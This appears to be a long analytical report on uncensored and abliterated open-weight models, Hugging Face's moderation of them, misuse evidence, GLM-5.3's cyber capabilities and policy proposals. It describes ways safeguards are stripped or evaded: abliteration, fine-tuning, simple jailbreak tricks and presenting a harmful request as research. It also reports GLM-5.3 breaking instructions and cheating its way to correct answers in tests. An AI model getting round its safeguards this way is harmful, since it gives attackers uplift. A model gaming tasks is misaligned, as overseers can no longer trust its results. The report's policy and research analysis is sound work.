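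Hugging Face may remove models based on how their creators describe them. That would explain why it took down one GLM-5.3 version and left up a related one with a more discreet name, but not why other models with equally blunt marketing stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported them, in which case removal depends partly on which pages readers happen to complain about.

Hugging Face could find most of these models without waiting for complaints, because their makers label them to attract users. Simple keyword matching classified 74% of the models correctly in Lin and colleagues' tests. If the company started deleting models with these labels, makers would have a reason to drop them, but users would then find the models less easily.

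Some creators set conditions on downloads instead. Users must accept terms before they can download the surviving GLM-5.3 version, for example. This may discourage casual visitors, but accepting terms doesn't prove what someone intends to do. Sokhansanj also points out that third parties who host a model on Hugging Face don't necessarily require the login that the original host does, so anyone may be able to download their copies.

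*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced on 3 September that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give Nvidia control of the policy. Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder." Nvidia is much richer than Hugging Face, so it could pay for more moderators and would have more to lose if an attack were traced to a model on the site. But a broad ban would be hard to square with Huang's promise, and Nvidia sells the kind of processors people use to run these models.

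### Weidmann's defence of Heretic

Weidmann describes what Heretic removes as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Its aim is simpler than that of Hartford's composable alignment, because the answering machine is the finished product.

Weidmann compared AI models to search engines in his interview with NPR. He argued that they process and retrieve information, that people can use them in many ways, and that criminals use them because they are tools. But a search company can remove a result or keep a record of a query, and nobody can do either for a model on a private computer. A model can also encourage its user, unlike a list of search results. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some abliterated models responded to talk of building a bomb with bubbly encouragement.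 He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

In his second argument, Weidmann objects that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate." This is close to Hartford's complaint about OpenAI's values, and both are better reasons for removing some refusals than for removing all of them.

Weidmann's third argument is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever." The premise is partly right, since the laboratories' vetting programmes already give some organisations more freedom than everyone else. But taking abliterated models off Hugging Face would still leave everyone with the ordinary open-weight versions, which can do most of the same things. For example, Hugging Face's staff used an unaltered GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Weidmann would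 need to show that refusals, rather than the cost of computers or the lead of the best closed models, keep ordinary people weak.

### Woodward's reply

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is very different from distributing such models to everyone without restriction. He called the open supply "a natural magnet for the bad guys."

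The 10a Labs data partly support him, because convenience seems to affect how many people build on these models. Developers were creating about 30 applications a month with uncensored models in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic, so the later increase in new models doesn't seem to have started it. The rise did coincide with improvements to Ollama, which makes models easy to install. If ease of installation matters this much, making the models harder to get could reduce their use even though it can't eliminate them.

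Heretic weakens Woodward's distinction, though. When removing refusals took expertise, a criminal without it had to rely on somebody else's upload. Now the same person can download an ordinary model and remove its refusals at home. If a platform deleted every abliterated model but left the tool available, it would mostly add a step. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face start removing the models.

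Both sides accept that uncensored models have good uses. Weidmann claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Weidmann's claim about most of the demand is harder to support, because general-purpose chatbots are the largest group of applications in the 10a Labs data, at 37%. This suggests that many users want something to talk to that won't refuse, which is neither research nor crime.

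Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, especially since producers lose control of a model once they release it. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn." According to 何, he wants researchers to look for a middle course that lets people customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Multiverse attempts roughly this with its altered Chinese models, which still refuse harmful requests. These models partly address Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what people may discuss, but they wouldn't satisfy his demand that everybody should have the same unrestricted models as the powerful.

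## What tests and incidents show about misuse

Critics such as Woodward fear that uncensored models help criminals, while Weidmann thinks people mostly want them for legitimate research. An uncensored model is more dangerous than the original only if it answers harmful requests that the original would have refused, the answers are useful, and somebody acts on them. There is good evidence that uncensored models answer such requests, but less evidence of uplift, meaning help in doing harm beyond what people could get from other sources, and very little about actual harm.

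### How often uncensored models answer

Researchers usually measure a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj reported that modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. The journal version, which covers 20 modified models, five unmodified ones and 50 requests, reports rates of 80.0% and 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the replies. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and disagreed with its compliance grade only once.

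These averages combine very different requests. Some count as unsafe only because they break Chinese rules on political speech, and the unmodified models answered several of those fairly often. When asked for harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the modified ones complied more than 75% of the time. So removing refusals makes a bigger difference for the requests that most people worry about than it does on average.

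Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models complied 69% of the time and the ordinary ones 23%. Fine-tuning raised compliance from about 21% to 78%, and abliteration from about 13% to 68%. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless. But they also had two AI models score how harmful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4 and the ordinary ones below 2.

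In July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but then answered it.

Two of the 27 were community builds whose makers had removed the safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two builds, with perhaps 90 responses each, are too few to establish a rate for the thousands of others, but the results are consistent with those of the larger studies.

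The pilot also showed that people can get around some refusals simply by lying about their purpose, without altering the model. When the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but presented it as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

### Whether the answers help

Tech Against Terrorism tested a claim that defenders of uncensored models often make, that the information is on the internet anyway. It had AI agents run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

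At least 13 of those 15 models still had their safeguards, since only two had been modified to remove refusals. Removing refusals makes such answers more frequent, but unmodified models sometimes give them too.

Grading text is also an indirect way to measure uplift. A person without the skill, equipment or materials may not be able to use a good written answer, and the pilot couldn't test that. Tech Against Terrorism has a stake in the subject, because it recommends that specialists like its own staff build the benchmarks that developers use.

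Its director also thinks the search-engine argument depends too much on the idea that a single piece of information enables someone to build a weapon. A chatbot can also correct a misunderstanding, help someone justify a target or take a lonely person's plan seriously, and these small contributions add up over a long conversation. This seems right about people who are radicalising alone, and it matches the encouragement that Hunter described to NPR. But the cumulative effect is very hard to measure, and the pilot graded only single replies.

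An uncensored model may also be worse at the task than the original. Tech Against Terrorism notes that abliterating the largest models has uncertain results and often damages their performance. Sokhansanj found little sign of damage in smaller models. In his tests, 2.6% of the modified models' replies were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models had no errors. He concludes that removing safeguards doesn't require giving up capability. However, the tests measured whether the models complied and whether the text made sense. Fluent instructions can still be wrong, and a criminal without expertise may not notice.

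### GLM-5.3

The search-engine argument is weakest for cyberattacks, because a capable model can carry out much of the work itself. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so they would gain most from a private AI agent that helps with many. He imagines an attacker casually supervising a team of such agents.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Selected security partners tested the model during the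 delay. Z.ai then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to trusted defenders that spring because the model could build exploits, or code that takes advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. In a separate test, a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals complied with every request.

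Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reports that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded Claude models. That result favors a company that sells closed models, so it matters whether others find the same thing.

Other evaluators mostly agree about GLM-5.3's capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

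The security firm Irregular tested whole attacks, in which building an exploit is only one step. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. A model that nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits may therefore still fail at most complete attacks. GLM-5.3 may also be hard to control, since it broke instructions in other Irregular tests (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

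Outside evaluations also give some support to Anthropic's finding about weak safeguards. In July, CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version, allowed it to help develop exploits. The same month, a joint British and American evaluation found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. The CAISI finding also helps explain why Hugging Face's staff could use an unaltered GLM-5.2 to investigate their break-in.

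If the original model refuses so little, removing its refusals can't help a determined attacker much. If a trick works 64% of the time, the lowest rate Anthropic found, and each try is independent, at least one of three tries would succeed about 95% of the time. Real tries may not be independent, since a trick that fails once may keep failing, but an attacker can also switch to a different trick.

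Removing refusals probably matters more for people who don't know any tricks for getting around them, and for long automated jobs, where one refusal can stop the work halfway. It also matters more for models that refuse reliably to begin with. For cyberattacks, though, most of the danger in GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai's decision to publish a very capable model with weak safeguards. Later removing its remaining refusals added comparatively little.

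Even at 4 bits each, the model's 320 billion parameters take up about 160 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Someone without expensive hardware would need a hosting service such as abliteration.ai to run it.

### What people have done with uncensored models

Researchers at 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications they found on GitHub (25%) as explicitly malicious. They define these in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* as applications designed for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails." They classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for good or harm.

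The last part of the definition is very broad. The sample included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were something else. Some may have been sexual chatbots, which the sample also included. There was also no category for harmless applications, so a private writing assistant would presumably count as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications that ran on uncensored models and judged 14, or about 6%, to be built for malicious services. Eleven of these offered roleplay and three offered storytelling that the study labels "not safe for work". One of the roleplay tools was a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The reviewers thought most of the other applications had benign purposes. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so neither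 gives a reliable rate, but 25% looks high for the share of developers building tools for crime.

The public websites in the same study are more worrying. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, and 43 of them offered services that the researchers considered malicious. Most of these were sexual roleplay, which the study treats as a cybercriminal activity even when it involves only adults. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. (The researchers had looked for sites that advertised uncensored or sexual services, so the high proportion isn't surprising.)

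Muah.AI, one of the roleplay sites, had more than 14,000 active users and ran on two versions of Dolphin under other names. It has reportedly hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The site bans such scenarios and has begun removing them, but Lin and colleagues found users disguising them to avoid the ban. This is the clearest link in the research between a well-known uncensored model and serious abuse. It also shows how composable alignment can fail when it depends on the deployer, because Dolphin came without refusals and users got around Muah.AI's own rules.

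Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The listings show that some criminals are interested in these models, but not that the tools worked or that anyone became a victim.

The cases NPR gathered are also mostly about intentions. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI got a recommendation for Heretic. NPR doesn't report that either person went on to commit a crime.

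The evidence of harm is much stronger for AI in general. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But that count covers AI tools of all kinds, and NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots that have guardrails. The tracker therefore doesn't show that uncensored models caused any of those deaths.

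In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, pointed out that no serious attacks involving GLM-5.3 were publicly known. If the model were as dangerous as its critics feared, one might have expected at least one such attack by then. This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster.

The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the model is safe, because its weights had been public for only about one or two months. Arrests and prosecutions usually come long after the conduct. Investigators may also find the damage from an attack without learning which model, if any, the attacker ran on a private computer. We can therefore learn little from the lack of reports about how much harm uncensored models do, and critics can't treat it as a sign of hidden attacks.

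Legitimate use is just as hard to observe. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Hunter said police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. These uses are plausible, but nobody seems to know how common they are.

### Proposals for developers and hosts

Tech Against Terrorism's director supports open-weight models in general. His main proposal is that developers try to remove a model's refusals before releasing it, and publish what they find. If the refusals were easy to remove and the model was very capable, the developer might release it only to selected users, or not at all. He also wants separate tests of whether a model complies with requests and how useful its answers are, since an incompetent model that complies is a different problem from a capable one that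 refuses. He knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove the model's refusals.

Every model would likely fail the test. He himself thinks that people can probably remove the safeguards from all open-weight models. If so, the test would rarely help a regulator distinguish between models, and the decision would depend almost entirely on how capable the model was. The test would still make companies be honest about how little protection their safeguards provide after release. If a developer did find safeguards that survived tampering, the test would give others a reason to copy them.

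Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might still limit misuse after refusals are removed, because abliteration can't restore knowledge that a model never learned. NPR reports early research in which developers filtered out material about biological weapons, and the models gave harmful information less often. Filtering would be much harder for cybersecurity, because finding and fixing a flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it.

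Z.ai's two-week delay was a milder version of controlled release. A delay can help if defenders use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. During Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 in critical software. But two weeks is probably too short to fix many flaws, and Western governments would have trouble forcing a Beijing company to wait longer.

An article in Lawfare argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about the security of government and private computer systems. It calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." Better security would help protect against attackers whichever model they used, so this is good advice for cybercrime. Better security would do much less about fraud, sexual abuse material or a chatbot that encourages someone to build a bomb, where there may be no software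 to repair.

The other main proposal is to give duties to the companies between the developer and the user, including model repositories and services that run models for customers. Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting services to make proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of refusals at scale. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, these companies can at least see who their customers are.

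But a host might struggle to tell a security tester from a criminal, as the commercial providers did during Hugging Face's investigation. Strict checks would also be expensive for small hosts, and customers who chose an open model for privacy would dislike them. Some customers would move to services in more permissive countries, or to networks of private computers like Dolphin's.

These duties would probably work best for very large models such as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home and which would be hard to run on a network of gaming computers. Tech Against Terrorism's director warns that size is only a practical obstacle, which disappears once somebody with enough servers offers a model with its refusals removed to the public. For smaller models that run on a laptop, there is no hosting company to make the checks.
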